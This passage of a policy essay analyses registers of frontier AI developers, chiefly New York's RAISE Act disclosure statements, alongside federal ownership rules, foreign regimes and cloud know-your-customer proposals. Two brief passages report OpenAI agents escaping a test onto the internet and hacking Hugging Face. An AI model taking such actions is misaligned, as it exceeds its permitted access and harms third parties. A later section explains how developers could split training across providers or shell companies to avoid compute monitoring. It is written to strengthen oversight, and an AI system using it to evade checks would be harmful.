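The US tried to collect owners' names from tens of millions of companies under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021. Reporting began in January 2024. As Brasher explains, a company had to report everyone who controlled at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it, giving each person's full name, date of birth, address and government identity number. It had 30 days to report any change. The reports went to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and only certain agencies could consult them. A public database would have raised the privacy objections that led the EU's top court to restrict access to ownership registers.

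The Act targeted shell companies, so it exempted companies with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in annual sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above both figures. If Tidewell had no sales yet, it would have had to report under the Act but would fall below New York's revenue threshold.

According to its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), FinCEN had estimated the first-year labour cost of the initial reports at $21.7 billion, or roughly $680 for each of about 32 million companies. Small businesses complained, and several sued.

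In 2024 a federal judge in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass the Act, but the order protected only the plaintiffs. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline for existing companies, a judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. Land Line's *BOI reporting* recounts that an appeal court revived the reporting duty on 23 December and that a different panel of the same court suspended it again on 26 December. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025, but a second nationwide order, also from Texas, lasted until 18 February.

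On 2 March 2025, under President Trump, the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against US citizens and domestic companies, and on 26 March FinCEN exempted them through an interim rule. The Act allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to investigators. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, estimate that about 20,000 companies are still covered. These are all foreign companies registered to do business in the US, and they do not have to name their American owners.

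Nine months later the government won the Alabama case on appeal. Brasher, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, held that the Act regulates economic activity because it effectively prohibits anonymous business dealings. The court also rejected the claim that compulsory reports were an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. It compared them to the forms that banks file for cash transactions above $10,000 (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*, 2025). It stressed that the reporting duty applied uniformly, covered limited information and came with restrictions on who could see it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2026 (Dickinson Wright, *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?*, 2026), but the Act now applies to less than 0.1% of the companies it was written for.

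FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will also delete the information it already holds about US persons, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). American companies had filed about 15 million reports, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. That is fewer than half of the companies covered, but the deadline kept moving, so the figure is not a fair measure of how many would have complied.

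Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. They argue that Congress never authorised the Treasury to exempt nearly everyone. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that domestic companies remain exempt in the meantime, and that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. Two local prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, brought a similar suit in November.

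The Treasury argues that collecting owners' names indiscriminately burdens honest small businesses and gives the police little of value. The prosecutors reply that nobody knows in advance which company will matter, and that without a list of owners they must subpoena one bank after another. Neither side has good numbers. Hardy and colleagues quote FinCEN's admission that its earlier estimates of the benefits were "partially speculative", because it had not yet done a quantitative analysis. The Treasury's cost argument is weak for AI developers, though, because a few dozen well-funded companies can fill in a form for a tiny fraction of what 32 million small businesses would spend.

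The exemption also makes it easy for a foreign company to avoid naming its owners. The company can form an American subsidiary and move its US business there, as Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* points out. A foreign AI laboratory that did this would have nothing to report to FinCEN, whoever owned it.

New York's ownership law for limited liability companies does not fill the gap in federal law for ordinary companies. It borrowed the federal definitions, so its scope narrowed when FinCEN narrowed them, and it now covers only companies formed outside the US. The legislature voted to restore its scope, but Governor Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025 because it would have imposed a duty that federal law did not. An official who wants to compare an AI developer's ownership list with another government record may therefore find neither a federal nor a state record.

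### Famous developers and unknown ones

Verifying Google's identity adds little, because its existence and its largest shareholders are already public knowledge. If an impostor filed a form in its name, a call to its legal department would expose the fraud. The ownership list is more informative for privately held developers such as Anthropic, particularly where an investment fund pools money from people whose names are not public. Still, a large investor in such a company would find it hard to stay hidden for long, because journalists and rivals watch it closely.

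With companies like these, officials should worry most about whether the emergency contact still works there and can still act alone. A passport check can't establish either. A better test is for the office to call the contact's number at two in the morning a few times a year and see who answers.

Suppose instead that an unknown company with one director and no history releases a model as capable as last year's best. Its certificate of incorporation is easy to get and proves almost nothing. Verifying the director's identity to a high level of assurance is worthwhile because it gives officials at least one real person to question. But the director may be a nominee, so checking who owns the company matters most, and official registers are weakest on ownership. Training a capable model is expensive, and the payments leave records. The cloud company that rented out the chips may know who paid,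 especially if the law requires it to check its customers.

New York's register will contain few companies of this kind because of its revenue test. The companies that must register are mostly those least able to lie about who they are.

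## Laws that make frontier developers register

New York's register is based on section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. Developers file the statements with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's banking and insurance supervisor, the Department of Financial Services.

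Section 1428 gives DIGIT no grounds for rejecting a complete statement or for later removing a developer from the register, so the ban on operating without a filing is not a licensing rule. A developer that submits accurate information and pays may keep operating, whatever DIGIT's staff think of its models.

The duty covers development as well as release, so a company that meets the revenue test must register even if its only frontier model is internal. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, found a way onto the internet during a test and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

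### What goes into the statement

According to the New York State Senate's text of the section, a developer must give its identity, every name it trades under, and the addresses of its headquarters and each office it has in the state. The list does not include the names of its models, where it keeps their weights, or an agent in New York who can accept legal papers. DIGIT can ask for more, because the section lets it design the form and decide what information to require.

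A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. If Tidewell grew large enough to register and filed on 1 January 2027, it would have to list an early investor who held 8% and sold out in 2023. The five-year rule makes it harder for owners to hide by moving shares to a friend shortly before the deadline, but an investor who has never held more than 4.9% does not have to be listed.

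For publicly traded companies the threshold is 50%, so the list will usually be very short, because no more than two unrelated shareholders can each own half of a company. The Act does not define "interest", which makes it unclear whether Meta must list anyone. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta but owns well under a fifth of its shares. Meta must list him if "interest" means votes, but has nobody to list if it means a share of the company's value.

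The section is hard to apply to Google for another reason. The Google company that trains Gemini is arguably closely held because it is a subsidiary, but its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Read literally, the section applies the 5% rule because of the subsidiary and the 50% rule because of the parent. The legislature probably meant the 50% rule to apply, since large shareholders of American listed companies already report their stakes to federal regulators.

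Each developer must also name three contacts to receive inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. The section does not require these contacts to answer at night or to have authority over the company's servers.

A statement lasts two years. The developer must renew it sooner if the model changes ownership or a reported fact changes materially. The Act gives developers 30 days to publish a changed safety framework, but this section sets no deadline for early renewal, so it is unclear when an outdated statement breaks the law. It is also unclear whether a new phone number for the third contact counts as a material change, though an official trying to call that contact would need it.

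DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It is uncertain whether the list will include owners. The New York State Senate's full text of the Act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the state's freedom of information law, but it has no similar exemption for disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request Tidewell's ownership list, and DIGIT would have to rely on the freedom of information law's general exceptions, such as those for privacy and trade secrets, to withhold any of it.

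The department divides the cost of running the system among the large developers in "pro rata shares". The section gives no formula, so the department could divide the cost equally, by revenue or by some other measure. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. If DIGIT recovered that sum in equal shares, ten developers would each pay $1.04 million, and thirty would each pay about $347,000. The budget includes money for building computer systems, so later years may cost less.

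### The portal

DIGIT had little time to prepare before the portal opened on 10 November. In September 2026 Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, though staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law. Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company.

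Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), published two days later, reported that the portal is behind a login and that neither the Act nor the state's announcement named any company that had registered. The lack of names is weak evidence about compliance, because developers had until 1 January and DIGIT had no deadline for publishing its list.

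According to National Law Review's guide, the person filing for a developer must get access to the portal, confirm that they have authority to act for the company, and submit the required information. The guide describes no further check by the state. If Ruth Amadi files for Tidewell, the state may therefore have only her word that Tidewell authorised her. Section 1428 does not require DIGIT to inspect her passport, Tidewell's share register or the board's resolution.

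DIGIT could probably require such evidence without a new law, because it controls the form and manner of filing. It could use New York's standard for identity checks in state services, which the state revised on 8 September and based on the federal guidelines whose three assurance levels the previous section described. Agencies choose the level that suits each service, according to Biometric Update's *New York plans digital identity overhaul with biometrics and fraud controls*.

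DIGIT's parent department also has experience checking owners. Its rules for cryptocurrency businesses require licence applicants to supply fingerprints and background reports for their senior officers and main shareholders. Requiring the same for every fund with a 5% stake in Anthropic would be excessive. But calling each company's legal department and getting a copy of its share register would take little effort, and would provide some evidence for the ownership claims on the list.

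### What it costs to ignore the law

A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, which DIGIT can impose after giving notice and holding a hearing. The duty to file begins at $500 million in annual revenue, so a full year of penalties, $365,000, would be about 0.07% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and about 0.004% for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

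The fee may be larger than the fine for not registering. In the example with ten developers, each owes a fee of $1.04 million, almost three times the yearly penalty. With only the daily penalty, Tidewell would save money by not registering. The section prevents this by letting DIGIT also levy an amount equal to the unpaid fee, so Tidewell would owe about $1.4 million for a year without registering. The wording does not make clear whether a developer that pays this amount still owes the original fee.

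The same penalty of $1,000 a day applies to false information until the developer corrects it. If Tidewell registered an invented owner and left the entry uncorrected for two years, it could owe $730,000. The section doesn't require an intention to deceive, so the penalty could also apply to an honest mistake. DIGIT therefore has reason to tell developers how to calculate indirect ownership before it starts fining them for wrong answers.

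The better-known penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are separate and require the attorney general to bring a civil action. They apply when a large developer fails to report an incident, makes certain misleading statements about catastrophic risk, breaks its own safety framework, or fails to "publish or transmit" a document the Act requires.

A missing disclosure statement arguably falls under the last of these. A statement sent through a portal is a transmitted document in the ordinary sense, and section 1428 allows its penalties to be added to others under the Act. But the Act uses "filing" for disclosure statements and "transmitting" for risk summaries, and it sets a separate penalty for late filing. The daily fine would take 1,000 days to match the attorney general's $1 million penalty.

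A spokesperson said New York could act against developers that do not register but declined to explain how, according to The Paypers. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit led by Cristy Phillips to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

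A court order might worry a large developer more than any of these sums. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other statutes. A judge could perhaps order an unregistered developer to stop serving customers in New York. No court has ruled on this, because the register is not yet compulsory.

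### Registers of models and services elsewhere

Unlike New York, which registers companies, the EU attaches the main filing duty in its AI Act to individual models. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the test for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute. The provider must do so within two weeks of the model meeting the test or of it becoming clear that the model will. A developer that plans a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider did not report it. The Commission must also publish a list of the models classified as posing systemic risk.

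Unlike New York, the EU requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative inside the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market, under Article 54. The representative must keep the provider's contact details and a copy of the technical documentation available to officials for ten years. Authorities can contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Commission's AI Office.

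If a laboratory in Hangzhou sells access to a frontier model in Paris and New York, officials following up French customers' complaints can contact a representative with an address in the EU. New York officials would have names and phone numbers for three people, who might all be in China. The representative helps when officials need someone to receive a document or answer questions, but may have no power to shut down a server. Providers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence need no representative unless their model poses systemic risk. Neither article requires the provider to list its shareholders or the Commission to check anyone's passport.

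China registers algorithms and the services that use them. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. In August 2023 the government extended the filing duty, along with a security assessment, to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China that could have the same effects.

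Filing a generative AI service in China is much closer to licensing than anything New York requires. Regulators question the provider and test the model's answers, including on politically sensitive subjects, before they allow the service to launch. A business that builds on a model already on file can usually follow a lighter procedure. Regulators had listed 346 generative services by the end of March 2025.

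China also has the strictest identity requirements. To use the algorithm filing system, a company must upload its business licence and identify its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm's security. This gives the state people it can find, but it reveals less about ultimate ownership than New York's 5% list. The generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They would not have required Z.ai to file when it tested Ox Alpha anonymously on foreign platforms for programmers, unless it was also offering the service to the mainland public.

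California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't create a comparable register. It requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new model, including a website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner to an appropriate authority if lives are in danger. The state learns a developer's name from these documents but doesn't collect a list of its owners.

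Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law but with independent audits, and mentions no register of companies or owners. An auditor has to know who its client is and who can sign on the client's behalf, so audits may give Illinois better evidence of a developer's identity than New York gets from a form.

| Law | What the official record covers | Who is named | Check on identity |
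|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | Developer, large owners, three contacts | The filer confirms their own authority; the Act requires no check by the state |
| EU AI Act | The model | Provider, and a representative in the EU if the provider is foreign | None prescribed |
| China's filing rules | The algorithm and the service | Provider and responsible individuals | Business licence and identity details |
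| California, SB 53 | No register; incident and risk reports | Developer | None prescribed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Reports and independent audits | Developer | None reported, though an auditor deals with the company directly |

The states could share what they collect. Narayan proposes that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The Act expressly allows DIGIT to send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. It has no such clause for disclosure statements, so DIGIT would need another legal basis to send its ownership lists to California.

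### From a register of models to a register of companies

The proposals before these laws were mostly for registers of models. In 2023 Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed that developers of large models give the US government a confidential description of each one, including its size, training and capabilities. Officials could have used their register, or the one McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024, to look up a particular model.

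New York keeps a register of companies, and the companies publish information about their models on their own websites. The Act requires a frontier developer to post a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions when it deploys the model. A large developer must also post summaries of its risk assessments. An official can combine the register with these reports, but a model that a developer uses only internally has no public report and no entry of its own in the register.

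New York kept the earlier proposals' requirements to provide contacts and keep filings up to date, along with the rule against operating without a filing. It left out both Hadfield's off-switch (the power to remove a model from the register) and any duty on customers to refuse unregistered models. Those omissions make the register much less intrusive, but also much weaker. If Tidewell's model turned out to be dangerous, DIGIT could not take it off the market by cancelling Tidewell's registration.

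The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no register. When Hochul signed it on 19 December, she issued a memorandum objecting that its duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with legislators, who introduced the amendment on 6 January and passed it by 11 March, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* recounts. The amendment created the new office and required companies to register with it. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million.

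Placing that office in the Department of Financial Services may matter more than the wording of the form. California assigned its reports to an emergency agency, while New York chose a department with a reputation for aggressively enforcing cybersecurity rules, as Jones Walker points out. A financial regulator is used to asking companies who owns them and fining them for wrong answers, but it has less experience deciding in an emergency whether someone should disconnect a data centre.

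### Is a register of famous companies worth having?

Critics can fairly object that New York will learn almost nothing from a form giving OpenAI's name and San Francisco address. Supporters can reply that the useful information is in later changes to the register. If a foreign state's investment fund buys 6% of a private developer, or a developer sells a model to another company, New York should learn of it from the register without an investigation. This reply is good for private companies but much weaker for listed ones, because their 50% threshold will miss nearly every such share purchase.

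Registration can also burden smaller firms, so New York's revenue test exempts any developer whose group takes in $500 million or less a year. For developers just above that threshold, the form is a minor expense, but the fee might not be. If each developer paid an equal share of the cost, $1.04 million, the fee would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.001% for one that earns $100 billion. DIGIT could largely remove this unfairness by dividing the cost according to revenue.

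Because of the exemption, only large frontier developers must register, but all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. DIGIT may therefore first hear of a small developer when it reports that its model contributed to a death. Officials would then have to work out who the company is, and whether the caller speaks for it, while they are responding to the incident. A free one-page form with a name, an address and an emergency number would fix this with little burden on anyone.

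A third worry is that a register helps thieves choose their targets. Owners' names are of little use to someone who wants to steal weights, and New York doesn't ask where developers store the weights. The contact list is more sensitive because it identifies three people at each company who expect calls from the government, which would help a fraudster posing as an official. Keeping those names off the published list helps, but it doesn't protect them if someone breaks into the portal.

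The incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal risks would be more useful to a thief than the disclosure statements, since they may describe weaknesses that a developer has not yet repaired. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT will receive its reports through a secure portal. The Act requires DIGIT to take all reasonable precautions to limit access to the internal-risk reports, but does not require the same for disclosure statements. DIGIT should store the disclosure statements and the safety reports separately, so that someone who steals a password for the register cannot also read the safety reports.

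### Federal efforts to displace state rules

Congress can override a state's AI law, a power called pre-emption, because the US Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme. A federal statute can do this expressly, with a clause that lists the kinds of state rules it displaces. Courts can also find a state rule pre-empted if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose.

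The broadest proposals would stop states from enforcing AI laws for several years. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a revised version. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced that September, would impose a five-year ban.

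The House's 2025 ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models in interstate commerce. A clause like that would almost certainly stop New York from enforcing section 1428, which forbids developing a model without a filing. The ban exempted some laws that treat AI like other technology, so every company's ordinary duty to register with a state would probably survive. New York could still demand an address for legal papers, but it would lose its list of AI companies' owners.

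A narrower federal law might displace only state rules on the same subject. If Congress regulated safety testing and incident reports, New York could argue that a list of shareholders is a different subject. That argument would be weaker if Congress also created a federal register of developers. If the law had no clause expressly displacing state rules, New York would have a good chance of keeping its form, because a company can easily give similar information to both governments.

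Under New York's Act, DIGIT can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then comply by following that standard and sending New York copies of its reports. This provision does not apply to disclosure statements, so a developer that registered with a federal agency would still have to register with New York unless Congress or the state changed the law.

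President Trump has also tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. The order does not cancel any state law by itself, and a federal agency can override a state rule only if Congress has given it that power. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, as Burgher Gray notes.

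None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and neither had the FRONTIER Act, the July bill that would create federal duties for many of the same developers. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's deadline, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

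## Developers who do not register, and how they might be found

The usual objection to compulsory registration, whether of guns or of AI developers, is that dangerous people will ignore it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A developer who means to do harm will not register.
2. Registration therefore burdens only developers who obey the law.
3. So registration does not make anyone safer.

Some dangerous developers, such as criminal groups, would certainly stay off a register because they have no reason to identify themselves to officials. But a developer can be dangerous without meaning harm. OpenAI is the kind of company that registers, and its agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. An organisation that follows the rules can also employ someone who does mean harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's laboratory for infectious diseases, sent the anthrax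 letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008, before any trial.

Registration burdens only the law-abiding if the state merely collects forms, because a developer that doesn't register loses nothing and saves the fee. It also burdens developers that stay off the register if the state punishes them for it and makes cloud companies turn them away.

The conclusion would not follow even if both claims were true, because a register that missed every criminal could still help officials reach a careless company before an accident spread. That benefit is modest, and it depends on the company responding when officials contact it.

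The objection leaves out a gap in New York's law. Because of the revenue test, a group that trains a frontier model and sells nothing does not have to register. The state cannot fine it for failing to file, or treat its absence from the register as suspicious.

### Pathogens, rifles and drones

The Federal Select Agent Program, the US register of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, probably has very high compliance, though nobody can count secret laboratories. It covered about 230 laboratories and other organisations in the early 2020s. Everyone with access to the listed agents must pass an FBI background check and repeat it at least every three years. Inspectors visit each registered organisation at least that often. A registered laboratory may send an agent only to another registered laboratory, and only after officials approve the transfer.

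Inspectors have found many problems. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the programme with the Department of Agriculture, told USA Today in 2015 that it had referred 79 laboratories for possible penalties since 2003. Nineteen of them had paid fines totalling more than $2.4 million. In the same year, a company in Maryland discovered that supposedly dead anthrax spores from a registered Army laboratory in Utah could still grow. The laboratory had sent live spores to almost 200 other laboratories over about a decade. Officials had missed the problem even though they knew where the laboratory was and who ran it.

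Laboratories register because their suppliers check for it, their grants depend on it, and universities have reputations to lose. These pressures do not apply to someone who wants to stay hidden. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed laboratory after noticing a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that should have been empty. The laboratory held vials whose labels named at least 20 infectious agents. It may have had no duty to register under this programme, because the CDC reported no agents from its controlled list, although a congressional committee criticised the CDC for not testing the samples.

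Registration of rifles in New York went much worse. The SAFE Act of 2013 gave owners until April 2014 to register what it defined as assault weapons. After a lawsuit, the state disclosed in 2015 that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons. The gun industry estimated that New Yorkers owned about a million, which would put compliance at roughly 4%. The estimate is rough, and some owners had lawfully avoided the duty by altering their rifles or selling them out of state. But even if the true number was only 250,000, fewer than one in five was registered.

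The owners had bought their rifles before the law required registration, so no seller could require them to register, and the state had no complete list of buyers to compare with the register. Many owners feared that registration would lead to confiscation. Several county sheriffs announced that they would not enforce the law. An owner who did not register risked little and was very unlikely to face an inspection.

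Drone owners had less reason to object to registration, which cost $5 and took a few minutes online. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened its register in December 2015 for drones weighing more than 250 grams, and nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first month. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, but Congress restored it that December. The register now holds about 800,000 drones. These figures are evidence that many people will comply with an easy rule, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody has a reliable count of unregistered drones.

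A police officer who sees an unknown drone cannot tell from a registration database alone whose it is, so the FAA added remote identification, which requires a drone to broadcast an identifying number, its position and that of its operator or take-off point. Manufacturers had to build this into new drones, so most buyers comply without doing anything. The FAA began penalising pilots for violations in March 2024. A person can still switch off the transmitter or build a drone without one, but anyone who has a receiver and detects the drone by other means will find the missing signal suspicious.

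*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar patterns in seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that compliance depended on capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify what firms did, and enforcement. Where any of these was weak, compliance was less consistent. New York's rifle register had clear enough requirements but almost no verification, and its AI register has the same weakness.

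Companies that train frontier models resemble pathogen laboratories in that they are few, need expensive supplies and care about their reputations. People who hold a copy of an open-weight model are more like rifle owners, because there could be thousands of them and they can keep the model at home.

### A charge that is easier to prove

Supporters of registration reply that failing to register is much easier to prove than a plan to cause harm. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail. The supplier grew suspicious when he called to ask why the order was late. Possessing plague bacteria was not a crime then, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud, and he received probation. Since 2002, knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration has been a crime punishable by up to five years in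 prison, and prosecutors no longer need to show what the person meant to do with it.

An official can quickly confirm that an AI developer is not on New York's register, but proving that it should be is harder. The state would have to show that the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million and that it had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The developer's accounts would establish its revenue, but a developer that hid its training run will not publish the number of operations. The best evidence of that number would be invoices for the chips, so the state would depend on another company's records.

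The reply also has legal and practical limits. Someone whose activity is already a crime may be able to refuse to register by invoking the right against self-incrimination. New York's fine of $1,000 a day has no effect on a group with no assets the state can seize.

### Making suppliers check

Most developers cannot afford to build their own data centres, so they rent chips from cloud companies, which already ask for a name and a means of payment. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these companies run bank-style checks on their largest customers.

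Under this scheme, a customer would give the cloud company its legal name, proof of incorporation, registered office, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also give the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of its key staff and every beneficial owner. The cloud company would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer planned to rent the chips to others. The steps are much the same as those for verifying a company that registers with the state.

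Only customers who used a great deal of computing would have to pass this check. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the training compute of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. In 2023 only a handful of models had used that much compute. The cloud company would track each customer's running total, issue warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the check.

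The cloud company would keep most of this information to itself, and would report a customer to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce only if the customer fitted a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Such customers might include a company on a US sanctions list, one with unexplained funding, or one that orders far more computing than the leading models need. The government could then tell the cloud company to pause or end the customer's service.

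Banks' experience suggests that such a duty achieves little until somebody enforces it. The Bank Secrecy Act required American banks to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce the requirement from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim recount that reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their cash into smaller deposits. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

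Banks' checks on their customers are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expect checks on computing to cost far less, because only a few large cloud companies would have to investigate a small number of very large customers. This is surely right at a high threshold, but if the government lowered the threshold to catch smaller developers, each additional customer would add to the cost.

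Egan and Heim hoped that the Corporate Transparency Act would make it harder to rent chips through a shell company. The Treasury has since exempted American companies from the Act, so neither a cloud company nor the Commerce Department can rely on a federal record of who owns an American shell company that rents chips. Egan and Heim's suggestion of government spot checks now looks more important than it did in 2023.

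### What one cloud company would notice

New York's threshold of 10^26 operations is large enough to be conspicuous. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer that wants to finish in 100 days therefore needs about 29,000 chips, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. If it used newer chips that were three times as fast, it would need fewer than 10,000.

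*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher figure of about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their top speed. By the arithmetic above, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the figure leaves a generous margin. A cloud company could hardly overlook an order of either size. Egan and Heim point out that chips in such numbers are scarce and that customers have to request them in advance, usually by negotiating with a sales team.

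The cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues note that providers already record the type of chip and the hours of use for billing, and that a customer can hardly falsify either. Most providers also record electricity use and traffic between machines. Large training runs have a recognisable pattern, in which thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data with each other but little with the outside world.

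Telling training apart from other work is less certain. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software sorted AI workloads by type with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves under controlled conditions. Even at that accuracy, a provider that screened 1,000 large jobs could misjudge 50 of them and might report innocent customers to the government. It would be simpler to ask the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips what they are doing, and to investigate if an answer does not match the customer's bill.

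A developer that wanted to avoid attention could divide the training run among ten providers. It could use them all at once or move from one to the next, taking a saved copy of the partly trained weights each time.

| How the developer rents | Chips each provider sees | Time | Operations each provider counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 29,000 | 100 days | 10^26 |
| Ten providers at once | 2,900 | 100 days | 10^25 |
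| Ten providers in turn | 29,000 | 10 days | 10^25 |

In both divided cases, each provider counts only a tenth of the threshold, too little to trigger even a warning at 50%. A developer that moves from provider to provider is easier to catch, because each provider still sees an order for 29,000 chips. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. A provider could then ask questions on the first day, before the total had grown.

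Using ten providers at once also hides the rate, but it is technically harder because chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and connections between distant data centres are much slower than those inside one building. Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet at roughly 1/200 of New York's threshold. It is uncertain whether a secretive developer could train this way efficiently at the full scale, and the developer would still have to spend about $14 million with each provider.

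To detect this, the ten providers would have to add up their figures, so both papers propose that they share information. American competition law makes companies nervous about sharing customer data with rivals. Egan and Heim answer that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have already accepted companies sharing information about cyber threats, and that new guidance or a statute could cover this case. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

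Comparing customer lists across providers fails if the developer gives each provider a different name, for example by using a separate shell company for each. The providers would then need to match beneficial owners or the bank accounts used for payment, so the sharing works only as well as the identity checks behind it. A government office that received reports of large orders from every provider could look for such links more easily than the providers could, but it would also create a sensitive record of who is developing what.

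### The American rule on cloud customers

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of people opening accounts, as a defence against foreign hackers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. The rule would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*.

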